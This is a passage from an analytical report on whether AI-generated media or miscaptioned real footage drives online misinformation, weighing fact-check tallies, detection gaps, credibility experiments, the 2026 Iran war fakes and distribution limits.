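All three tallies are two years old. No comparable tally of the November 2026 American midterms seems to have appeared in the month since the vote, which is unfortunate because far more campaign advertising used AI in 2026 than in the previous election cycle.

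### Differences between media and between events

The evidence for premise 1 is strongest for video, where three-quarters of the items in CONVEX were miscaptioned. But AI-generated items are also increasing fastest in video, so the video figure, which pools data up to January 2026, is the most likely to be out of date. The majority was always smaller for images, mainly because still pictures are easy to edit. Weighting items by engagement would shrink both majorities a little, since AI-generated posts are over-represented among the most popular ones.

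There is hardly any evidence for audio. CONVEX contains only images and video, and Dufour and colleagues' detailed typology does not cover sound. Some fakes also combine media in ways that fit the categories poorly. EDMO reports that during the World Cup, people used AI to alter match commentators' words and insert racist remarks. If the match footage is genuine, such a clip is both real footage and synthetic media.

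EDMO's lists of the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe show how much the technique varies by event. In June 2026, one story consisted of AI-generated videos of women at the World Cup. Another used out-of-context images and videos to misrepresent protests in Albania against a property development by Jared Kushner, the American president's son-in-law. Some of that footage showed football fans in Poland and Spain. A third story, about Pride parades, used both techniques. The other two were the Ebola story and a false report that President Zelensky of Ukraine had died in a Russian raid.

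In September, EDMO listed AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet, and a mixture of misleading and AI-generated content presented as showing Ukrainians being forced to the front. It described the other three stories only as misleading content. AI was therefore involved in two of the five leading stories in each month, although it featured in only 15% of all fact checks. Ten stories are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the overall share may not apply to the claims that spread most widely.

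Misinformation about the protests in France in the autumn of 2026 included both old footage and generated images. Kliszcz (2026), in *French protests spark wave of fake content and online disinformation*, reports that some of the footage in circulation came from protests in previous years. IDMO describes generated images of looted shops, Paris in flames, and police officers marching in solidarity with the protesters. Old footage of French riots is easy to find, so people who wanted to exaggerate the violence didn't need to generate images, though some did.

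## What counts of caught misinformation leave out

Premise 2 of the argument from cheapfakes is that what fact-checkers and researchers observe reflects what does harm. The evidence that real footage predominates comes almost entirely from items that somebody caught, and harm depends on more than their number. Roughly, for each kind of media:

harm = number of items × average views per item × average effect per view

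CONVEX and the fact-check surveys count items. They leave out items that nobody noticed, that fact-checkers did not check or that circulated privately, and they give a post with 50 views the same weight as one with five million. Some of these gaps understate the role of synthetic media and others overstate it, so their sizes matter. Measuring the effect per view requires experiments, but data on posts give some idea of the other two factors.

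### Fakes that nobody notices

Some fakes are good enough to pass as real. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked visitors to a website to tell real photographs from pictures generated by Midjourney, 20 at a time. Over 233 sessions, 165 people got 54% right, barely better than guessing, and practice helped little. But Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, and people averaged only 7.3 seconds on each. The test also lacked the clues that surround a real post, such as the account's history and other users' replies.

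It takes only one viewer to recognise a fake and write a note about it. If each viewer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, a fake with 100 viewers gets a note about 10% of the time, and one with 5,000 viewers more than 99% of the time. The chances aren't really independent, since a fake that fools one careful viewer will probably fool the next. Even so, a fake is most likely to escape the counts when few people see it, unless it is so good that hardly anyone can recognise it.

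Old footage is also easier to expose. A fact-checker who suspects the flood clip in the Marren Bridge story can run a reverse image search on a frame and find an earlier copy with its original date, whereas a generated clip has no original to find. Dufour and colleagues found that fact checks that mention a reverse image search almost always report a successful one, probably because writers leave out the failures. If fact-checkers also drop claims they can't settle, the counts will overrepresent media with a traceable original.

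The timing of Community Notes fits this account. According to Chrysidis and colleagues, the median time to a first note was 11.7 hours for AI-generated images and 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images. Once somebody had written a note, however, raters agreed more readily about AI-generated content. Among videos, 36% of AI-generated posts had at least one note on which raters reached consensus, compared with 30% of miscaptioned posts. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI output still contains visible flaws, which convince raters once someone points them out. But perhaps only the flawed AI videos attract notes, in which case raters would agree more often because the system misses the convincing ones.

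### How many fakes would have to be missing

We can't count unnoticed fakes, but we can work out how many synthetic images note writers would have to miss for them to be as common as miscaptioned ones. Suppose that note writers flag a fraction *p* of miscaptioned images and a smaller fraction *q* of synthetic ones. The true numbers are then proportional to CONVEX's shares divided by these fractions, 60.2/*p* and 16.3/*q*, which are equal when *q*/*p* is 16.3/60.2, or about 27%. For example, if note writers caught half of all miscaptioned images, they would have to catch fewer than one in seven synthetic images for the two kinds to be equally common. For video, the same calculation gives a *q*/*p* of about 17%.

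But Premise 1 requires a majority, and miscaptioned images would lose theirs sooner. If note writers flag edited and miscaptioned images at the same rate, miscaptioned images fall to half of the total when *q*/*p* is 44%.

A note can also correct a fake without identifying it as one. Someone who drove across the Marren Bridge this morning can write a note saying it is still standing, without realising that the clip is synthetic. About 40% of the notes on CONVEX's AI-generated images contain no explicit reference to AI. An unrecognised fake would probably be classed as miscaptioned, and the researchers would miss the error in their hand check if they couldn't recognise the fake either.

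| Error in the count | Size needed to make synthetic media as common as miscaptioned media | Size needed to end the miscaptioned majority |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images flagged less often | 27% of the rate for miscaptioned images | 44% |
| Synthetic videos flagged less often | 17% of the rate for miscaptioned videos | 19% |
| Synthetic images filed as miscaptioned | 36% of the "miscaptioned" images | 17% |
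| Synthetic videos filed as miscaptioned | 42% of the "miscaptioned" videos | 34% |

Miscaptioned videos would remain the majority even with a large error of either kind, but the majority for images could disappear if one in six of those labelled "miscaptioned" were an unrecognised fake. An error that large seems unlikely for the whole period, since note writers often expose old footage by linking to an earlier copy, which rules out a recent fabrication.

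Among recent images, it is less unlikely that synthetic ones are as common as miscaptioned ones. Between 17% and 25% of the 2025 images in CONVEX were AI-generated. If the share was 25% and edited images stayed at 23%, about 52% were miscaptioned. The two kinds would then be equally common overall if note writers flagged synthetic images at 48% of the rate for miscaptioned ones. Checkers who rely on software are also missing a larger share of synthetic images. Google's Gemma 3 recognised 82% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 62% of those from late 2025.

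### Limited attention

Fact-checkers' choices can also make synthetic media look more common than it is. Dufour and colleagues interpret the brief spike in fact checks per AI image in early 2023 as a sign of how important fact-checkers considered such images. Novelty therefore probably inflated the AI share, but only for some months. Fact-checkers may still be more interested in AI stories, but this measure would miss that if they check many different AI images once each.

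Chrysidis and colleagues cite research finding that the most active tenth of Community Notes contributors wrote about 58% of the notes. If a few hundred of these people start looking for AI videos, the share of notes about AI videos will rise even if the number of such videos on X stays the same.

Limited capacity causes a different problem by hiding the total number of false claims. Imagine a network that can check 1,400 claims a month, about the volume of the European fact-checkers in 2026. In the first month, 10,000 false claims circulate, of which 1,500 involve AI. If the network chooses at random, it checks 210 AI cases and reports a share of 15%. If the number of false claims of every kind doubles the next month, the network still checks 210 AI cases and reports 15%.

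Suppose instead that AI cases rise to 6,000 while the other 8,500 stay the same. The reported AI share rises to 41%, and checks of other claims fall from 1,190 to about 820. It would look as if AI had displaced old footage, even though the new AI cases only added to the total. In both examples the reported share is accurate, so capacity doesn't bias the evidence for premise 1. But premise 4, that better generators add little harm, depends on the total, which we can't infer from the share.

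In practice, fact-checkers' capacity is limited but not strictly fixed. When video misinformation grew, Dufour and colleagues did not see an equally strong slowdown in fact checks of images, which suggests that fact-checkers took on more work and devoted most of the increase to video. The number of fact checks therefore depends on both how many falsehoods circulate and the resources available to check them.

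These counts mostly miss private messages. *Visual Misinformation on Facebook* (Yang, Davis and Hindman) cites two studies of WhatsApp images, one of about 550,000 from Brazil and India and one of 1.6 million from India. Both found a lot of misinformation, and in the first, people kept sharing a significant portion of it after fact-checkers had debunked it. But both studies drew their images from public political groups, and nobody has a comparable sample of family chats or telephone calls. For political rumours, it is hard to say which kind of media the counts understate more, because old clips are as easy to forward as generated ones. For fraud, they almost certainly understate synthetic media, since a call in a cloned voice leaves no public post to flag.

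### Weighting posts by reach

An accurate count of posts could still mislead if one kind of media reaches far more people. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its combined likes, reposts and replies were in the top 1% for its month and medium. They divided each category's share of the viral posts by its share of all posts. The average monthly ratio for AI-generated images was 1.56, so they appeared among the viral posts 56% more often than their share of all posts would predict.

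Multiplying this ratio by the category's overall share gives a rough estimate of its share of the viral posts.

| | Share of all items | Ratio among viral posts | Estimated share of viral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 16.3% | 1.56 | 25% |
| Edited images | 23.3% | 1.02 | 24% |
| Miscaptioned images | 60.2% | 0.91 | 55% |
| AI-generated videos | 12.8% | 1.25 | 16% |
| Edited videos | 9.3% | 1.13 | 11% |
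| Miscaptioned videos | 75.6% | 0.97 | 73% |

The image shares add up to 104% because the ratios are averages of monthly figures, while the overall shares pool several years. Scaled back to 100%, AI-generated images make up about 24% and miscaptioned images 53%. Miscaptioned media is therefore still the majority even among the most popular posts, though only barely for images. With both corrections combined, AI-generated images would be as common as miscaptioned ones among viral posts if note writers flagged them at about 46% of the rate at which they flagged miscaptioned images. A gap that wide is harder to believe for viral posts, because so many potential sceptics see them.

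Engagement doesn't measure belief either. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts attracted relatively more likes, while miscaptioned posts attracted relatively more reposts and replies. Someone can like a generated picture because it is pretty or funny. A repost does more for a campaign because it puts the claim in front of new people.

In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) studied 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had at least one Community Note raters had found helpful. They identified 7.3% of the posts as AI-generated. These posts got 40% more views on average than the others, so they drew about 10% of all views in the sample. The comparison group includes text-only posts, so part of the difference may come from having a picture or video at all.

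The accounts that posted AI-generated misinformation were newer and had fewer followers, an average of about 596,000 compared with 882,000. AI-generated posts still got 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes after controlling for the account, topic, tone and type of media. These adjusted figures are better for judging whether AI content attracts attention in its own right, although an observational study can't establish that. The unadjusted 40% is the right figure for estimating how much people saw, because it includes all the extra views, whatever caused them.

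The AI-generated posts were also less serious. Nearly 19% were about entertainment, compared with 10% of the other misleading posts, and a smaller share were about politics or health. Gemma 3 rated 77% of the AI-generated posts low in believability, compared with 62% of the others, and human coders who compared pairs of posts largely agreed with its ratings. If views were spread evenly across the believability ratings, AI-generated posts would account for about 6% of the views of posts with at least medium believability. That is slightly less than their share of posts, so on this estimate their lower believability more than offsets their extra reach.

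But this estimate has the same weakness as the raw counts, because believable fakes are less likely to get a note. The AI posts in the sample may therefore be less believable than AI misinformation in general. The data also end in January 2025, before the release of the generators that preceded the later surges in CONVEX. Drolsbach and colleagues give good evidence of how far recognised fakes spread in those two years, but weaker evidence of how convincing today's fakes are.

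### Samples that do not start from caught falsehoods

Checking a random sample of posts avoids relying on fact-checkers' choices of what to check. Yang and colleagues did this with Facebook posts from the three months before the 2020 American election. They collected 13.3 million image posts from political pages and public groups, drew 4,000 at random and identified 1,000 that concerned American politics. Two experts examined each image with its caption, source and date, and judged that 226 contained misinformation.

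If a quarter of the whole collection concerned politics, as the sample suggests, it contained about 750,000 misleading political posts, many of them repeats of the same image. By comparison, Dufour and colleagues gathered about 136,000 fact checks on all subjects, spanning many years. A single fact check can cover thousands of copies of a post, but fact-checkers clearly see only part of what circulates.

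The random sample still supports the view that simple methods predominate. *Visual Misinformation Is Widespread On Facebook* (Texas A&M, 2023) reports that memes with misleading text, screenshots of fake posts and misrepresented real images outnumbered doctored images. One widely shared picture supposedly showed the television presenter Chris Wallace with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but the man with Wallace was the actor George Clooney. Because many of the memes and screenshots made their false claims in words, the finding is stronger evidence that deceivers can manage with simple methods than it is for premise 1.

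Fakes can also go unrecognised in a random sample. The experts relied on reverse image searches and existing fact checks, so a perfect fabrication might have fooled them too. This hardly mattered in 2020, but it would matter if the study were repeated today.

Misleading images got no more engagement than accurate ones once the researchers accounted for the size of the group or page. But they could not rule out that misleading posts help a page gain or lose followers over time (Hendrix, 2023, *On Facebook, Visual Misinfo Widespread, Highly Asymmetric Across Party Lines*).

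A newer study, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o instead of experts to identify AI-generated images. The model classified 12% of about 2.5 million images from posts about the 2024 American election as AI-generated. It had performed very well on a test set, but that set consisted of ordinary web photographs and images from collections of AI output. Chrysidis and colleagues found that three similar models wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of authentic images from real posts on X.

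If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 12% of authentic images, the true share of AI images could be close to zero. If it flagged no authentic images but recognised only 55% of AI images, as GPT-5-mini did in the same tests, the true share would be about 22%. Many of these images were presumably jokes or illustrations, so even an exact figure would not measure deception.

The strongest evidence against premise 2 concerns vaccines. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied 13,206 widely viewed links about COVID-19 vaccines from the first three months of 2021. They first ran randomised experiments in which thousands of people saw headlines from 130 stories and reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict how persuasive each link was, then multiplied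 each prediction by the number of people who saw the link.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view but got only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. According to *Study*, a CIDRAP news article from the University of Minnesota, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while vaccine-sceptical links without a flag lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. The story said the cause of death was uncertain, but its headline got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

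These are estimates of people's stated intentions, extrapolated from a small set of headlines. Facebook may also have reduced the reach of links that fact-checkers flagged, so the low number of views may partly reflect successful fact-checking. Even if the estimates were off by several-fold, most of the estimated harm would still come from links that weren't flagged.

Premise 2 is therefore false as a general statement about harm, but this does not make generators more important. The unflagged harm came largely from news stories with suggestive headlines, which resemble miscaptioned media more than deepfakes and need no AI, and the newspapers were not running deception campaigns. In the random sample from Facebook, the material outside fact checks was also mostly simple. Simple methods therefore probably still predominate in public posts, though this conclusion is more certain for video than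 for recent images.

The vaccine study also shows that a single item can cause much of the harm. When one headline outweighs everything that fact-checkers flagged, the share of each technique among thousands of posts is a poor guide to which technique the most damaging post will use. Even if deepfakes were only 1% of false items, one of them could do more harm than all the rest.

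## Whether miscaptioned footage can do the work of a fabrication

Premise 3 is that deceivers have adequate substitutes for synthetic media, such as old footage, an edited picture or an actor. An adequate substitute must be affordable and deceive about as many people as synthetic media would.

### What the fakes of 2024 would have cost without AI

The main evidence on cost is Kapoor and Narayanan's review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which estimated that replicating each of 39 deceptive uses of AI would cost a few hundred dollars at most. Four of the 39 were financial scams, and the other 35 were attempts to deceive people about politics.

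One of Kapoor and Narayanan's two main examples is the New Hampshire robocall that cloned President Biden's voice. Everyone who answered heard the same recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. They also doubt that it worked, since voters had to believe that the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million, far more than the voice cost.

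The other example is a set of images that Donald Trump shared to suggest that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Some were AI-generated pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, but two were real photographs of a Trump supporter who is also a Swift fan. Handing out free T-shirts at a rally would have produced more real photographs like these. Another image showed Swift in front of an American flag, with a caption urging people to vote for Trump. Anyone could have added the caption to an existing photograph of her, and Kapoor and Narayanan could not tell whether the image involved AI.

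Old footage could not have replaced the robocall, because no recording existed of Biden telling people not to vote. An impersonator could have, but that recording would also be a fabrication. Most of the cost estimates are for substitutes of this kind, so they support premise 3 as stated but not the stronger claim that old footage with a new caption can replace a fabrication.

The sample is also small, and it comes from a database that journalists compiled, which leaves out any fakes they missed. The German Marshall Fund's list for the same elections has 133 entries, although it starts in September 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their low total could mean many cases are missing. The cases show only what people chose to make with the generators of 2024. Newer ones can produce footage of a crowd fleeing a burning skyscraper, and a video editor would probably charge far more than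 a few hundred dollars for that.

At $200 each, 100 edited items a week would cost more than $1 million a year. A government can afford that, but most people who post fakes for advertising money can't. An editor also needs hours or days, by which time public attention may have shifted to another story. Old footage avoids both problems, since finding a clip can take minutes and usually costs nothing. Generators therefore save deceivers the most time and money when they can't use old footage.

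### Experiments that vary the format

Whether old footage can replace a fabrication depends on how people react to it. In the autumn of 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether deepfakes deceive more people than the same falsehood in another format. They worked with industry partners and a professional actor to fabricate a scandal about the American politician Elizabeth Warren. A representative sample of 5,724 Americans then scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed. Each group's feed contained the scandal in one of four formats (a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text report or an impersonator's skit), an ordinary attack advertisement, or no false item.

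The deepfake video deceived 42% of people, the fake audio 44% and the fake text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people feel worse about Warren, but not significantly worse than the other fakes or an attack advertisement did.

The same people then tried to tell real news clips from deepfakes. Only 21% recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one of Trump announcing his resignation. WashU reports that 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. A deceiver who uses real footage therefore can't count on people believing it is real.

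*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) did find an advantage for video. The study used 72 real clips, made up of 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. Its 7,609 participants watched a clip, read a detailed transcript of it or saw nothing. Watching the clip rather than reading the transcript increased belief that the events had happened by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 videos, enough to move a typical person from the middle to about the 60th percentile. But video shifted opinions on the issue by only 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations more than text did.

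The larger effect applies to the Marren Bridge campaign because its false claim is that an event took place. A campaign that wanted to turn people against a tax would gain much less from video. However, the old flood clip is also a video, so the results of Wittenberg and colleagues are a reason to doubt that text can replace a generated clip, but not that old footage can. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reviews research that suggests something similar about pictures. People find a false claim more credible with an image than without one, and a written rebuttal does not remove the image's advantage.

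Few experiments compare synthetic media with cheapfakes directly. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) reports two, which used political videos with a similar anti-immigration message. Participants found the deepfakes less credible than the cheapfakes, and neither was more credible than the same disinformation in text. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes* (2024) reports two experiments, with 874 and 733 participants, on footage taken out of context. These videos were also no more credible than text or still images, but they could mislead people when other users endorsed them.

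Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) provide the most complete comparison in *Beyond Credibility*. In spring 2023 they showed each of 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. All four used an interview in which she stressed the importance of Christian values in Europe. The first post had an accurate caption. The second had the same video with a false caption stating that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The third had the false caption and audio spliced in from another interview, in which she did say that Christian refugees were welcome. The fourth was a deepfake in which she appeared to state a preference for Christian refugees.

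Participants rated the post's credibility, their belief that she favoured Christian refugees and her integrity, each from 1 to 7.

| Version | Credibility | False belief | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Edited video, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | about 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

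(The paper prints 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but the differences it reports between groups imply 2.73.)

The deepfake was the least credible version but still raised the false belief by 0.54 points. The false caption alone raised it by 0.40 points, which was not statistically significant. But the two effects differ by only 0.14 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the experiment is too imprecise to show whether the miscaptioned video had most of the deepfake's effect or little of it. Average false belief was highest for the edited video, which needed no AI. Only the deepfake significantly damaged von der Leyen's reputation.

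Weikmann and colleagues made their deepfake with a phone app, Reface, and a human voice imitator, and they acknowledge that a better deepfake might have been more credible and more misleading. Other experiments also suggest that quality matters. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 participants and found that people had more trouble recognising deepfakes when the voice came from the best text-to-speech software than when it came from an actor. Comparing costs alone may therefore overstate how well an impersonator could replace the Biden clone.

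*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish experiment by Gillian Murphy and colleagues with 443 participants. The researchers asked an undergraduate to make the most convincing deepfakes of Irish politicians he could. After reading about an invented event, 6% of participants falsely remembered it. This rose to 14% for the audio and video deepfakes, and to 25% for a better one made with a paid service. The effect on voting intentions was less consistent. The paid version made people 23% less willing to vote for Simon Harris, but audio alone reduced their willingness by 31%, and the fakes about Mary Lou McDonald had no effect.

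Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 Americans false headlines with pictures from Midjourney. Participants' belief in a headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point they gave its picture for realism, on a scale from 0 to 10, and 0.29 points higher for each extra point they gave it for providing evidence. Guo and colleagues expect better image generators to make people more susceptible to misinformation.

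But no participants in the experiment saw the same headlines with old photographs. The researchers also found the pictures first and wrote headlines to match, as people do with old photographs. An authentic photograph is already realistic, so a generator mainly helps when no existing photograph strongly supports the claim.

Recent experiments with current video models mostly test whether people can recognize generated clips. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) paired clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney with similar human-made videos, and studied whether people could tell them apart and whether they would share them. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants judged whether each of 36 silent clips was real or AI-generated. Neither experiment tests whether a generated clip makes people believe a false claim more than an old clip with a false caption does.

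### The war in Iran

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, AI-generated videos and fake satellite images of the war collected hundreds of millions of views, according to BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team. One of the videos, showing missiles striking Tel Aviv, appeared in more than 300 posts. Synthetic media spread this widely even though a war should favour old footage, which is plentiful and easy to miscaption because one explosion looks much like another.

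Deceivers kept using old footage. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes a viral clip of a car accident in Riyadh that people passed off as the aftermath of a drone attack on the American embassy there. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) reports that pro-Iranian accounts posted old videos to exaggerate the damage from Iran's missiles, and that others used clips from video games.

EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports 665 fact checks about the war in March. That month, 338 of the network's fact checks on all subjects involved AI. Even if all 338 had been about the war, they would have made up only 51% of the war fact checks. The true share was lower because some were about elections in Hungary and Slovenia.

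Novelty does little to explain why the synthetic clips spread. According to EDMO's *The First AI War*, generated scenes of a ruined Tel Aviv had already flooded social media when Israel and Iran fought in June 2025. Not every fake depended on the newest generators, either. A Belgian fact-checker cited by EBU said a clip of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa in Dubai was clearly made with an older model, with smoke and debris that looked like a cartoon.

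A better explanation for some of the clips is that a generator can match the picture to the claim. No archive could have supplied the video of the Burj Khalifa in flames, which got tens of millions of views, or the pictures of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln sinking and an Israeli battalion surrendering to Hezbollah. Real footage of the fighting was also scarce. EDMO's *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026) attributes the shortage to military censorship and argues that people who posted old footage also exploited the shortage. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral* adds that satellite companies such as Planet Labs delayed their images of the region by two weeks instead of four days.

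Other popular fakes did not need an AI generator. People could have used old footage for the missiles over Tel Aviv, and many did. One of the more sophisticated fakes, a satellite image of heavy damage to an American naval base in Bahrain, was based on a public satellite image from February 2025. BBC Verify noticed that three vehicles were parked in the same places in both. A skilled editor could have painted the damage onto the same image, but few editors work fast enough without pay, since the fake began to spread the day after the real strikes on the base.

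Payment for views also had a role. X's head of product said 99% of the accounts spreading AI-generated war videos were trying to profit from the platform's revenue-sharing programme. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher, told BBC Verify that X might pay $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. At that rate, even 300 million such views would earn no more than $3,600, though Graham calls viral AI content "a money printer". A creator who paid an editor $200 for a clip would need about 17 to 25 million verified views to break even. Creators seeking these payments therefore need material that costs them almost nothing.

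However, old footage also costs almost nothing and can earn money from views. Payment therefore explains why people posted so many false clips better than it explains why they chose synthetic ones. In early March, X announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without a label would lose their payments for 90 days. The rule did not cover old footage, so it should have pushed profit-seekers towards miscaptioned clips. But AI fakes were still spreading on X in mid-March, according to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026). Without counts from before and after the announcement, we can't tell whether X enforced the rule poorly or creators had other reasons to prefer AI.

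Propaganda is one such reason. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI fakes in the first two weeks, and the analytics firm Cyabra found that most served pro-Iranian propaganda. That finding is compatible with X's figure, because someone who only wants money can still post propaganda if it attracts views.

The war is therefore good evidence that deceivers will use synthetic media even when old footage is plentiful, but weaker evidence that doing so deceived more people. We have no total for old footage to compare with the hundreds of millions of views of synthetic media, and we don't know how many of those viewers would otherwise have watched a miscaptioned clip and believed the same thing.

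### Without generators, or without old footage

Most of the false claims in this section could still be made if every image, video and voice generator disappeared but old footage, editing software and actors remained. They could also still be made if generators worked as they do now but nobody could repost or edit old footage.

| False claim | Without generators | Without old footage |
|---|---|---|
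| Missiles have devastated Tel Aviv | Old explosions and video-game clips | A generated clip |
| The Burj Khalifa is in flames | An edited photograph, but hardly any convincing video | A generated clip |
| Taylor Swift has endorsed Donald Trump | A real photograph with added text | A generated picture |
| President Biden is asking people not to vote | An impersonator | A cloned voice |
| Von der Leyen welcomes only Christian refugees | A real interview with a false caption or added audio | A deepfake |

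Without generators, deceivers could still make most of their claims, but with less convincing evidence. The loss would be greatest for claims about a recognisable person, place or object in a situation that no camera has recorded. Someone could still claim that the Burj Khalifa was burning, but would have only a still picture or plain text to support it. If the results of Wittenberg and colleagues apply to fabricated events, switching from video to text would reduce belief by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Deceivers would also work more slowly, and some would give up on claims that needed an editor. Live impersonation would be affected more, because no finished recording can replace it.

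Removing old footage would have hindered deception campaigns much more in 2020, when few people could have generated footage of a riot or a flood. By 2026, generators can produce most such scenes, but they can't produce a real recording of a real person, which can survive scrutiny that a fabrication might not. Someone who suspects the von der Leyen interview and checks it for signs of AI will find none, because only the caption is false.

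Generators and old footage can usually replace each other, so while both are available, having slightly more or less of either makes little difference to a campaign. The transport minister's confirmation in the Marren Bridge story is an exception, because no old interview contains it and an impersonator would have to fool people who hear the minister on the news every week.

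## Reach, accounts and credibility as the limiting inputs

If old footage and generated clips can usually replace each other, something other than media probably limits most deception campaigns. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think it is distribution. They argue that generative AI makes a false story cheaper to produce but no cheaper to put in front of people. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, likewise said in 2024 that operators who have content but no credible way to deliver it will struggle, KQED reported.

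Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that people look for stories that fit what they already believe, so misinformation mostly succeeds with people who agree with it, and extra items compete for the same readers. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that producing more misinformation increases its spread only if false stories are scarce or people want ones they can't find. They see no evidence of either. Conspiracy theories, for example, are easy to find all over the world but more popular in more corrupt countries.

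If distribution is the limit, a campaign that acquires more accounts will deceive more people, but if demand is the limit, extra reach will achieve little because most of the additional viewers won't want the story. Demand changes with events. In Cesarini's *Flooding Reality*, the chair of EDMO's executive board argues that censorship during the war in Iran made verified information scarce and left room for falsehoods. People who can't find out whether the Marren Bridge is still standing have the kind of unmet demand that Simon, Altay and Mercier did not find in peacetime.

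### Exposure to Russian accounts in 2016

One of the best tests of these claims predates generative AI. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that about 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week for 470 pages, accounts and groups before the 2016 American election. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times and collected the posts in their feeds. They estimated that at least 32 million Americans could have seen the agency's posts on Twitter in the eight months before the election.

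Most of these people saw very few Russian posts. One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

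Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes. They estimated that the posts changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. An effect at the upper end would still matter in a very close state. The study is observational, and its estimates depend heavily on a few people, since 1% of the sample is about 15 respondents.

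The result supports the claim about demand. The people who saw the most Russian posts were mostly committed Republicans, so the agency had few votes to gain from them. The result is weaker evidence about how the same posts would have affected undecided voters, because the agency barely reached them. Its total reach was enormous, but it may still have reached too few persuadable voters.

Production and distribution are also harder to separate than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. By election day, 75% to 80% of the exposures came from retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts the respondents followed. Better content can therefore increase reach if it makes people more willing to share it.

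### A propaganda site that adopted a language model

*Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares a Russian operation's output before and after it adopted AI. The operation ran DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. At first, its operators copied articles almost word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT. From 20 September 2023, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media, with a chosen slant.

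The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier period before AI, and its range of topics widened. The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets persuaded readers. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

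The language model therefore increased quantity without an obvious loss of quality, but the operators had probably not been short of articles. They published 22,889 between April and November 2023, about 94 a day, and copying had taken almost no effort. AI may have helped them more by changing the wording, since searching for a sentence no longer led to the source article.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues think the routine articles mainly served to make the site look genuine, so that it could pass off more than a dozen invented stories as news, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one of them, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The study measured output and persuasion rather than readership, so it doesn't show whether AI brought the site a larger audience.

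### Borrowed credibility

Two Iranian operations that used ChatGPT to write articles differed mainly in where they published them. In the 2024 operation, operators ran five websites that posed as progressive and conservative news outlets, and posted comments from about a dozen accounts on X. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* reports no evidence that real people picked up or widely shared the material.

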